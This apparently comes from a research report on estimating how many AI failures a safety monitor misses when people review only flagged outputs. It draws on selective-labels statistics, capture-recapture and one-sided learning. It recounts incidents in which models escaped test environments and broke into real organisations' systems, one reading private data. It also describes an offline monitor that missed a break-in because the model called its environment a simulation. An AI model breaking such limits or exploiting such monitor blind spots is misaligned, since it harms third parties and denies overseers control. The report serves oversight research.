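They also describe human reviewers as the last line of defence when monitors fail. This overstates the reviewers' present role, because those who read only what the monitor flags cannot catch the failures it misses. Apollo's measure would rightly count those failures as misses, but a poor score could come from a weak monitor, weak reviewers or both. To find out which, a company would need GovAI's stage-by-stage figures or flaws planted directly in the reviewers' queue.

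Other industries already run tests like this. Pistillo and colleagues cite the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray feeds of airport screeners. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Testers in both fields have a good idea of what they are imitating, but much less is known about what sabotage by an AI agent would look like. Pistillo and colleagues also expect seeded tests to overstate real-world detection, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

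Both proposals include a metric for delay. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays would grow if flags arrived faster than people could review them. At 50 reviews a week, a backlog of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear.

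Delay figures from real incidents have their own selective-labels problem, though. An undetected failure has no detection time, so an average delay covers only failures that somebody eventually found. A company could report an average of 18 minutes while other failures went undetected in its logs for months.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed old transcripts and found failures that had gone unnoticed for months. On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into practice targets.

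Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have obtained internet access. The incidents involved six runs. In each incident, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

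Nobody had reported these failures. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't detected the activity. So if Anthropic had checked its monitoring against outside complaints, as OpenAI did with employee reports, it would have found no misses. The models were also running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

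Anthropic calls its review proactive. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that the review started only after OpenAI's disclosure. The office also argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates fit both descriptions, since Anthropic found the incidents before the victims did but went looking because of another company's failure.

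The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had relied on AI agents to do the search because of the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. It came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. When it scanned them, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

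The fourth incident was therefore in transcripts that the July scan had not covered. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) also reports that the first review missed a separate batch and that a scan of that batch found the incident. Anthropic needed a complete list of the transcripts to scan. It would have needed a better scanner if the July scan had covered the January transcript and passed it as harmless.

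The January run also shows how long a failure can continue when nobody is watching. According to SecurityWeek, the model had disabled its intended target by mistake and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the setup prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a third party's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. Anthropic found the transcript about seven months later.

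After that discovery, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team and many from non-cyber evaluations and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for its results. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

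Finding the four incidents again is a useful check that the wider scan works, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with employee reports. Anthropic already knew about those four, so finding them is evidence only of the scan's recall on similar incidents. An incident that looked different might have escaped both the earlier searches and this one.

A better reason to trust the first stage is that a model can hardly break into a real system over the internet without some address appearing in the transcript, so a search for addresses should catch nearly every such break-in. But the search wasn't meant to find other kinds of failure. A transcript of an agent falsifying an experiment without going online could remain among the other 472 million.

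Anthropic's introductory account of the search doesn't mention people reviewing a sample of those 472 million transcripts. Even a very low failure rate could matter in a group that large, since one incident per 10 million transcripts would mean about 47 incidents. A small random sample would almost certainly contain none of them, but it could reveal more common failures that the search terms had missed.

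The reviewer in the second stage was also a model, Claude. A person would need more than 150,000 hours to read 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each, and the transcripts are often long. The four incidents came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Some automated review was unavoidable, but the statement that there were no other serious incidents depends on how well Claude could recognise them.

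Anthropic did test its monitors on the real incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A new offline monitor, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness by reading the model's reasoning, caught the other incidents but would have missed the one that Anthropic considers the most worrying. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this description and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

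A seeded test would have revealed this weakness only if someone had thought to include a case where a model was wrong or misleading about whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic writes that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such a task to its pre-release testing, which will help with the next failure of the same kind.

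### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

A monitor can't flag an output that never reaches it. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in "most" deployment settings. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the tokens (units of text a model processes) from software that runs agents at Anthropic passed through one of the main monitors at some point. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had expanded offline monitoring to cover most other internal agent use of its frontier models.

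The largest gap Anthropic has disclosed involved contractors rather than internal agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it, based on the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

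The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so the traffic left no record in any review system, and a team looking through its flags would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and later acknowledged that the report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk.

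The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could review them afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that a person had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

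Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That evidence covers all of the traffic, flagged or not. Staff read only 92 transcripts, however, and applying their verdicts to the rest means assuming that Sonnet 5 missed little. Anthropic also said that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

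The 30 randomly chosen transcripts could show whether the red-teaming exercises were what they appeared to be, but not what Sonnet 5 had missed in the rest of the contractor traffic, because they didn't come from the transcripts it had left unflagged. None of the checks described above involved people reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs.

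## Can statistical assumptions replace labels on unflagged outputs?

Several statistical methods estimate outcomes in unlabelled cases by combining the labelled cases with an assumption about the rest. In flag-only review, some of these methods give a range for the number of missed failures, and others give a single figure. A team would have to read unflagged outputs to check the assumptions behind most of these methods.

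### Assuming that unflagged outputs fail less often

One mild assumption is that a monitor does no worse than chance, meaning that unflagged outputs fail no more often than flagged ones. In the running example, 20% of the flagged outputs are failures. If at most 20% of the 999,000 unflagged outputs are failures, the monitor missed at most 199,800, and its recall is at least 200 / 200,000, or 0.1%. This is five times the worst-case floor of 0.02%, but still too low to be useful.

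Stronger assumptions raise the floor further.

| Assumed maximum failure rate among unflagged outputs | Most missed failures possible | Lowest recall possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the same as flagged outputs | 199,800 | 0.1% |
| 2%, a tenth of the flagged rate | 19,980 | 1.0% |
| 0.2%, a hundredth | 1,998 | 9.1% |
| 0.02%, a thousandth | 199 | 50.1% |

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators for ranges like these. The analyst limits how far unlabelled cases can differ, on average, from labelled cases with the same recorded features. The method then calculates the best and worst performance that the limit allows. The paper recommends basing the limit on knowledge of the field and reporting the whole range, so that readers can at least see how much the answer depends on the limit. But the review records contain no evidence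 for choosing a maximum of 0.2% over one of 2%. Comparing outputs that share a feature also requires some flagged outputs with that feature. If the monitor flagged nothing in Swahili, the team has no failure rate for flagged Swahili outputs to compare against.

Some comparisons between algorithms have the same result whatever the missing labels are. Liu, Molinari and Velez look for such comparisons in their work on algorithmic frontiers, which concerns the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. A regulator might ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. To answer this when labels are missing, Liu and colleagues take the case most favourable to the current algorithm, in which every unlabelled person turns out exactly as it predicted. If a challenger still makes fewer errors for both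 groups, it will do so whatever the true labels are. Their result covers one measure of accuracy (the share of people classified wrongly) and one of fairness (how similar the two groups' selection rates are).

The same reasoning can help a team choose between monitors. Suppose a new monitor flags all 200 confirmed failures, drops 300 of the old monitor's 800 false alarms and flags 50 outputs that the old one didn't. If all 50 are harmless, which is the best case for the old monitor, the new one still makes 250 fewer errors. If *k* of the 50 are failures, it makes 250 + 2*k* fewer, because each failure removes a false alarm from the new monitor's count and adds a miss to the old one's. So the team can tell that the new monitor is more accurate without reading any of the 50, although it still doesn't know either monitor's recall.

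This count is simple enough to work with a fixed threshold. The paper's theorem is more general but excludes any group of cases with no labels, such as outputs that score below the threshold. Liu, Molinari and Velez again assume ignorability and positivity to estimate the trade-off exactly.

### Using decision-makers who differ

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and a stricter colleague releases 70 of his 100. To find out how an algorithm would do if it also released 70, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, ranks them by the algorithm's predicted risk and removes the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are all known, because the judge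 released them all. If seven of them failed to return to court, compared with ten of the 70 whom the stricter judge released, the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

Random assignment makes the two judges' caseloads comparable, even on traits that nobody recorded. The paper reports useful comparisons between human decisions and machine predictions on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. But contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. It also can't show what would have happened to the ten people she jailed, some of whom the algorithm might have released.

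The counterpart in AI review is a flag threshold that varies at random. A single fixed threshold is like a court with one judge who applies the same rule to everyone, so there is no second caseload to compare. Suppose software instead tosses a coin for each output to choose between the usual threshold, which flags 0.1% of outputs, and a lower one, which flags 1%. Reviewers read every flagged output.

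| | Usual threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs assigned | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Flagged and read | 500 | 5,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 100 | 160 |

Reviewers would have found about 320 failures if the lower threshold had applied all week, compared with 200 under the usual one. The usual threshold's recall is therefore at most about 62.5%. Reviewers have in effect read a random half of the outputs that score between the two thresholds, so weighting works for those outputs. But they have still read nothing that scores below the lower threshold, and they had to read 5,500 outputs instead of 1,000.

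Chen and colleagues try to estimate outcomes for the whole population from differences like these. They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects whether a case gets a label but is unrelated to the true outcome. With two decision-makers, their formula for the failure rate among cases with the same recorded features is

(difference in the share of cases confirmed as failures) / (difference in the share of cases labelled).

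The first difference between the two thresholds is 0.032% − 0.020% = 0.012%, and the second is 1% − 0.1% = 0.9%. The formula gives a failure rate of about 1.33%, which would mean about 13,300 failures in the week and a recall of 1.5% for the usual threshold.

That estimate is probably far too high. The 1.33% is the failure rate among outputs between the two thresholds, where lowering the threshold revealed 60 failures in 4,500 additional outputs. It would equal the overall rate only if those outputs failed as often as outputs in general. If the monitor's scores carry any information, outputs just below the usual threshold should fail more often than those far below it.

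Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct only if, among cases with the same recorded features, any unrecorded factor that makes getting a label depend more on who decides is uncorrelated with the outcome. They consider this condition too strong for most purposes and derive bounds for when it fails. They also assume that every case has some chance of getting a label, which isn't true of outputs below the lower threshold.

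In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, economists approach the same problem by imagining a judge who receives defendants at random and releases nearly all of them. The misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the average for all defendants. Courts don't have such a judge, so the researchers estimate the average from how release and misconduct rates vary across real judges. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) use the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City. They report that correcting for the missing outcomes made their algorithms' predictions more accurate and removed the discrimination they had measured.

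Courts have no judge who releases every defendant, but a team reviewing AI outputs can create the equivalent by setting the monitor's threshold to zero for a small random share of outputs. The monitor will flag every output in that sample, and the sample's failure rate will estimate the rate for the whole week. But the team is then running a random audit and no longer needs the instrumental-variable formula.

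### Extrapolating below the threshold

With a fixed threshold, a team can still see how quickly failures become rarer as scores fall and extrapolate that trend to the unread outputs. In the running example, the 100 highest-scoring outputs contain 95 failures and the top 1,000 contain 200. Many curves pass through those two points. The table shows what three of them imply for all 1,000,000 outputs.

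| Assumed pattern | Total failures | Missed failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count levels off soon after the threshold | About 200 | About 0 | About 100% |
| Reading ten times as many outputs always finds 105 more failures | 515 | 315 | 39% |
| Reading ten times as many outputs always multiplies the count by about 2.1 | About 1,870 | About 1,670 | 11% |

The team could use its other verdicts to see which curve fits best within the top 1,000, but a good fit there doesn't establish that the pattern continues for the next 999,000. Suppose the model also produces 1,800 failures that the monitor can't recognise, scattered evenly across the range of scores. Only about two of them would fall in the top 1,000, where they would hardly affect the curve.

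More elaborate models have a similar weakness. The Heckman model, a classic correction for non-random samples, assumes that the unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that without further constraints, only assumptions about mathematical form determine the model's parameters, and only weakly. They propose constraining the model with facts from outside the data.

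### Adding outside facts

Balachandar and colleagues study medical tests, where a result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Their model gives each patient a risk of disease that depends on recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with this risk but can also depend on other factors, such as access to health care. They add two constraints:

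- The *prevalence constraint* fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease.
- The *expertise constraint* assumes that at least one feature doesn't affect who gets a test once risk is taken into account. A patient's height, for example, might affect her chance of a cancer test only through her risk of cancer.

They prove that, on average, fixing one of the model's parameters never makes the estimates of the others less precise. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, except that the expertise constraint didn't improve accuracy for the parameter measuring the importance of unrecorded factors.

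They then applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram during a ten-year period, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is about 1.5% of the whole group. The researchers used published cancer statistics to set overall prevalence at 2%, so women who had cancer but no mammogram would make up the remaining 0.5% or so. That implies a cancer rate of roughly 1% among women without a mammogram.

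Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the model no longer predicted cancer in a large share of untested women and produced a more plausible age trend.

Balachandar and colleagues could also test their predictions on some of the women who had no mammogram, because a subset attended a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed with cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is better evidence than the model's fit to the tested women. But the women who returned may differ from those who didn't, and the comparison still required outcomes for women who were initially untested.

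Knowing the prevalence would be enough to calculate the monitor's recall. But the result is very sensitive to the figure used. Recall is 10% if the prevalence is 0.2%, but 80% if it is 0.025%.

Public health agencies have spent decades estimating how common diseases are, but AI developers have no equivalent source for how often a particular model fails on a particular week's traffic. A figure from an older model or a set of test prompts would help only if the failure rate were the same in both settings. The obvious way to get the right figure is to label a random sample of all outputs, including unflagged ones.

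The expertise constraint is no easier to justify for a monitor. A team might assume that an output's length affects flagging only by changing the risk that the output is a failure. The team has the length and score of every output, so it can check whether the monitor flags long outputs more often. But if the monitor does, this could be because long outputs fail more often or because the monitor gives length too much weight. To tell which, the team needs verdicts on outputs of different lengths, including ones the monitor didn't flag.

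### Trusting agreement among experts

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* fills in some missing labels with the experts' own judgement. For the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a call worker would order an investigation. That decision is recorded for every call, so selective labels don't affect this step. If the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%, they labelled the call as negative, meaning the child would not have been placed outside the home. They then trained their risk model on the real labels plus these added ones. One version also used weighting to correct for the remaining imbalance.

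The method assumes that experts are right when they consistently reject a type of case, but it doesn't require them to agree in general. If the aim is to reproduce judges' decisions, the assumption seems safe for some cases, such as defendants whom the law bars from bail, because every judge must reject them. It is less safe if the aim is to predict what those defendants would do if released.

In the researchers' partly artificial data, adding the labels greatly improved predictions for the calls that workers would have screened out. But the researchers had set the outcomes of all those calls to negative, which guaranteed that the experts were right. In the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because few calls had a predicted chance of investigation low enough to be given a label.

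In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to records in which only one expert assessed each case. They check whether a predicted decision draws on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone generally can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups, but acknowledge that this check isn't conclusive.

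In AI review, a team could apply the same idea to several monitors. With only one monitor, trusting its confident verdicts could mean counting every unflagged output as harmless, which makes recall 100% by assumption.

Using more monitors makes the assumption less circular. Suppose the team runs three other monitors on the unflagged outputs, and all three confidently pass 990,000 and disagree about the other 9,000. If unanimous verdicts are always right, all the missed failures are among those 9,000, so recall is at least 200 / 9,200, or 2.2%. Reading all 9,000 would take about 150 hours and give an exact figure under the same assumption.

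But the monitors may have been trained on similar examples, or may all be versions of the same language model, and so make the same mistakes. In the child maltreatment case, a person had at least considered every call before screening it out, whereas nobody has read any of the 990,000 outputs that the monitors passed.

### Estimating the total from two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If half the marked fish turn up in a second catch, the ecologists infer that this catch contains about half of all the fish. A team can use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, with two monitors in place of the two catches.

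Suppose the original monitor, A, found 200 failures among a million outputs. A second monitor, B, scores the same outputs, and reviewers read everything it flags and confirm 150 failures. The two monitors have 100 failures in common.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by A | 50 | *x* (unknown) |

B found 100 of A's 200 failures, or half. If B also found half of all the failures, its 150 imply a total of 300. More directly, the estimate is

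200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

The two monitors found 250 different failures between them, so *x* would be 50. A's recall would be 67% and B's would be 50%.

The estimate assumes that the monitors are independent, so that B is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not A caught it. Two monitors built for the same purpose probably aren't independent, because both can easily catch an obvious threat and both may miss a subtle error in working code.

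Suppose the model produced 2,000 failures, of which 300 are blatant and 1,700 are subtle. Monitor A catches 67% of the blatant failures and monitor B catches 50%, independently of each other, but neither ever catches a subtle one. The three known cells in the table would have the same expected values as before, and the estimate would still be 300. But *x* would be 1,750, and the monitors' recalls across all 2,000 failures would be 10% and 7.5%.

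The general formula shows which way the error runs. Let N be the true number of failures, *a* and *b* the two recalls, and *c* the share of failures that both monitors catch. Replacing the counts with their expected values gives an estimate of

(*a*N × *b*N) / (*c*N) = N × *ab* / *c*.

If the monitors are independent, *c* = *ab* and the estimate equals N. If they tend to catch and miss the same failures, *c* is larger than *ab* and the estimate is too low. In the example with 2,000 failures, *ab* is 0.0075 and *c* is 0.05, so the estimate is only 15% of the true total. The estimate would be too high if the monitors specialised in different failures, such as one in code and the other in conversation, because they would overlap less than chance predicts.

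A third monitor would help the team see whether particular pairs tend to catch the same failures, and statistical models can adjust for that. But the adjustment still depends on an assumption about the failures that all three missed. The team could also plant failures and check whether the monitors miss the same ones, although this would cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

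The ratio of the two monitors' recalls doesn't depend on the independence assumption. A's recall is 200 / N and B's is 150 / N. N cancels in the ratio, so B's recall is exactly 75% of A's, whether the total is 300 or 2,000. This requires reviewers to read everything each monitor flags on the same traffic and apply the same standard throughout.

This *relative recall* shows that A finds more failures than B, but not that A finds enough of them. The ratio would be the same if A and B had recalls of 67% and 50%, 10% and 7.5%, or 1% and 0.75%. The 250 distinct failures do cap A's recall at 80% and B's at 60%.

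### Which assumptions need labels on unflagged outputs

A team can verify some of these assumptions from its own code and existing records. It can confirm in the code that thresholds vary at random and count how often monitors agree in the records. The remaining assumptions are about outputs that nobody has read, so the team can't verify them this way.

| Method | What the team can check without new labels | What it can check only with labels on unflagged outputs |
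|---|---|---|
| Bounds based on an assumed maximum | Failure rates at different scores above the threshold | Whether unflagged outputs fail more often than the maximum allows |
| Randomly varying thresholds | Whether the assignment was random | Whether outputs below the lowest threshold fail as often as those between thresholds |
| Extrapolation from scores | How well the curve fits flagged outputs | Whether the curve holds below the threshold |
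| Known prevalence | Whether the figure allows for the failures already confirmed | Whether the figure is right for this model and traffic |
| Agreement among monitors | How often the monitors agree | Whether the outputs they all pass are harmless |
| Capture-recapture | How many confirmed failures the monitors share | How many failures they all missed |

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in predicting patients' neurological recovery. Weighting and imputation (filling in missing values with estimates) rest on stated assumptions, but they can't supply a patient's true outcome when nobody observed it. The assumptions are especially hard to justify when the same kind of judgement that the model is supposed to inform also determines which patients' outcomes are known.

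The study therefore uses experts' opinions of what would have happened. AI developers can instead label the logged outputs. By labeling a random sample of the unflagged ones, they could test the assumptions in the last column and also estimate the number of missed failures without relying on those assumptions.

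## What happens when a monitor is retrained on the outputs it flagged?

Reviewers' verdicts are an obvious source of training data for the next version of a monitor. But when reviewers see only flagged outputs, the current monitor determines which outputs get verdicts. Any kind of failure it never flags will be absent from the training data, so the next version will probably miss it too.

### The loop

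Suppose a model produces two types of failure. The monitor catches 80 of the 100 type A failures each week and none of the type B failures. Type B failures then rise from 100 to 400 a week, perhaps because users have found a new way to misuse the model.

| Per week | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Type A failures | 100 | 100 |
| Type B failures | 100 | 400 |
| Outputs flagged | 400 | 400 |
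| Failures confirmed | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 80 / 200 = 40% | 80 / 500 = 16% |

The team can see only the number of flags, the number of confirmed failures and the precision, and none of these has changed.

After ten weeks the team has 800 confirmed type A failures and 3,200 false alarms, and it retrains the monitor on them. Suppose the new version catches 90 type A failures a week with the same number of flags. Precision rises to 22.5%, which gives the team good reason to think the retraining worked, but recall is only 18%. Testing the new monitor on held-out verdicts wouldn't reveal the low recall, because those verdicts don't include any type B failures either.

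How the team treats unflagged outputs affects what the new monitor learns about type B. If the team leaves them out, the monitor has to extrapolate from the flagged ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that a model trained this way learns something narrower than intended, which is whether a suspicion was right in cases someone already suspected. The team might instead use its millions of unflagged outputs as examples of harmless behaviour. Up to 4,000 type B failures from those ten weeks would then be marked as harmless in the training data, and the monitor would learn to pass them.

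The loop can break by chance, because the monitor may flag a few type B failures that resemble type A. Reviewers will then label those failures, and the next round of training will include them.

### Learning from one-sided feedback

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named this kind of problem. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. It can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The learner can make two mistakes, tasting a bad apple or discarding a good one, but it only discovers the first. For a monitor, flagging an output corresponds to tasting an apple, and failures are the good apples because they are what reviewers want to find.

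A monitor can make many more mistakes when it learns the correct verdict only for the outputs it flags. Suppose a million outputs fall into 1,000 kinds, with 1,000 outputs of each, and at most one kind consists of failures. A monitor that learned the correct verdict after every output could pass everything until the first failure appeared and flag that kind from then on, making at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it must flag an output of every kind to be sure of finding the bad one, which could cause 1,000 false alarms. If it flags nothing, it could miss 1,000 failures.

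Both of those numbers are the square root of a million, and the square root also appears in the general result. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a bound from the original work. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it received every verdict. A randomised version of it that receives one-sided feedback over T cases makes, on average, at most

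M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes.

A rough argument explains the second term. Suppose that, with a small probability *p*, the monitor flags an output it would otherwise pass. Over T outputs, this adds at most about *p*T false alarms. A miss that full feedback would have corrected immediately now recurs about 1/*p* times before a random flag exposes it, so there are about M₋/*p* misses. The sum of false alarms and misses is smallest when *p* = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). With a million outputs and M₋ = 1, the best *p* is one in 1,000, which gives about 1,000 wasted reviews and up to 1,000 missed failures.

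Raman and colleagues prove that when one unknown kind of output is the failure, no method can keep its mistakes from growing with the square root of T, the number of outputs. If instead every kind except one is a failure, a monitor can start by flagging everything, see all the verdicts and make only one mistake.

Unlike the learner in this theory, a team with a complete log can look through all the outputs and choose which to read first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner with that freedom. Some problems become much easier, but their theorem implies that finding one unknown bad kind still requires roughly as many mistakes as the square root of the number of cases. Choosing the order doesn't help if nothing distinguishes the bad kind until someone reads an example of it.

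Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, describe a practical rule from the original work. The learner tastes an apple that it predicts to be bad with probability

√((*m* + 1) / *t*),

where *m* is the number of mistakes found and *t* is the number of apples tasted so far. With no mistakes, the probability is 10% after 100 tastings and 1% after 10,000. Finding three mistakes would double the second figure to 2%.

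Brantley and colleagues used the rule in a system that labels words in text. A simple heuristic suggests each label, and the system asks a human expert mainly when it predicts that the expert would disagree. It also sometimes asks when it predicts agreement, because otherwise it would never get the correct label when that prediction is wrong. They counted mistakes separately for each label the heuristic could suggest, because some labels were far more common than others. A team could similarly keep separate counts for each language or type of task.

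*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) presents a learner that explores without making random choices, although its guarantee is slightly worse for some problems. These guarantees compare the learner with a fixed rule for telling good apples from bad, but failures change over time. If type B first appears in the third year, a review rate that has been falling since the first year will be near its lowest by then. A team that expects new kinds of misuse should therefore set a minimum rate.

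### When past findings decide where people look

Type B was invisible from the start, but a feedback loop can also draw attention away from something people were already finding. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

In the simplest model, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood, and the officer draws a ball to decide where to go. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Suppose a visit reveals a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other. In the long run, the officer goes to the second neighbourhood every day, although visits in proportion to crime would send the officer there only about 52% of the time.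 Even when the two rates are equal, the visits settle at a random split rather than an even one, and that split depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the police but ended up with all of them.

A review team could make the same mistake by dividing its time between two kinds of suspicious output according to how many failures it had found in each. Eventually nobody would read the kind that failed 10% of the time, so nobody would notice if its failure rate rose to 30%.

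Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. When the model gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, its formula gives the busiest Oakland district a share of about 60%, much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. User complaints could help a review team in the same way, if users report bad outputs at their true rate for every kind of output.

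The proposed correction is to discard more of the incidents police discover in places they visit often. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the software drops 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. Each neighbourhood then contributes records at the same rate per crime, since 90% × 10% equals 10% × 90%. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of inverse-probability weighting. In their simulations it brought the software's predictions close to the correct split, though they remained noisy.

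The correction needs known visit probabilities, which the simulations had because a weighted coin toss decided where police went each day. It also needs visits to reveal crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might stop working if they don't. Finally, police must keep visiting both neighbourhoods. Type B is like a neighbourhood that police never visit, so it has no records to reweight.

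### Which outputs to label

To escape the loop, a team has to label some outputs that the monitor didn't flag, and it can choose them in several ways. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*, compared some of these ways on computer-security alerts, using a classifier that decides which alerts a human analyst should see. They replayed old alerts in time order. Whenever the classifier's scores shifted noticeably, they got labels for a batch of recent alerts, typically about 50, and used these to update the classifier while keeping its threshold fixed.

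The hardest stream contained about 845,000 alerts, of which 1.9% were important.

| Alerts chosen for labelling | Recall | False positives per million unimportant alerts | Labels used | Original detections lost | New detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 36.1% | 1,688 | 0 | – | – |
| Nearest the threshold | 40.5% | 3,894 | 2,000 | 2,333 | 3,045 |
| Highest scores | 50.3% | 4,747 | 2,000 | 1,224 | 3,511 |
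| Random | 70.2% | 10,081 | 2,000 | 1,011 | 6,497 |

Random labelling nearly doubled recall. But these figures also imply that precision fell from 81% to 57%, so a team that judged the monitor by precision would have rejected the version that had the highest recall.

The comparison doesn't establish that random labels are the best choice. The classifier updated on random labels flagged almost three times as many alerts as the original, and the one updated on high-scoring alerts might have caught more if it had flagged as many. Timing also mattered, since labelling the same number of random alerts (2,000) on a fixed schedule, instead of waiting for the scores to shift, raised recall to only 44.7%. The researchers caution that the policies requested labels at different times, and that their replay supplied every label instantly and without error.

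Labelling the highest-scoring alerts is the closest of these policies to flag-only review, and it still raised recall by 14 percentage points. So retraining on the cases a monitor ranks highly can help, presumably when new threats resemble old ones enough to score highly. It wouldn't help with type B failures if their scores were always low.

On another stream, the original classifier already caught 99.2% of attacks. Random labelling used 932 labels and gained one detection, while false positives rose from 1,084 to 4,044 per million. Labelling the highest-scoring alerts used 632 labels and reduced false positives to 980 per million, but with a net loss of five detections. Random labelling wasn't worthwhile here because there were almost no missed attacks left to find, which a team reviewing only flagged outputs couldn't have known.

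Retraining also made the classifier miss things it used to catch. On the hardest stream, retraining on labelled alerts near the threshold raised recall slightly, but the classifier missed 40% of what it had originally detected. A team can look for such losses by running the old monitor alongside the new one and reviewing the outputs that only the old one flags.

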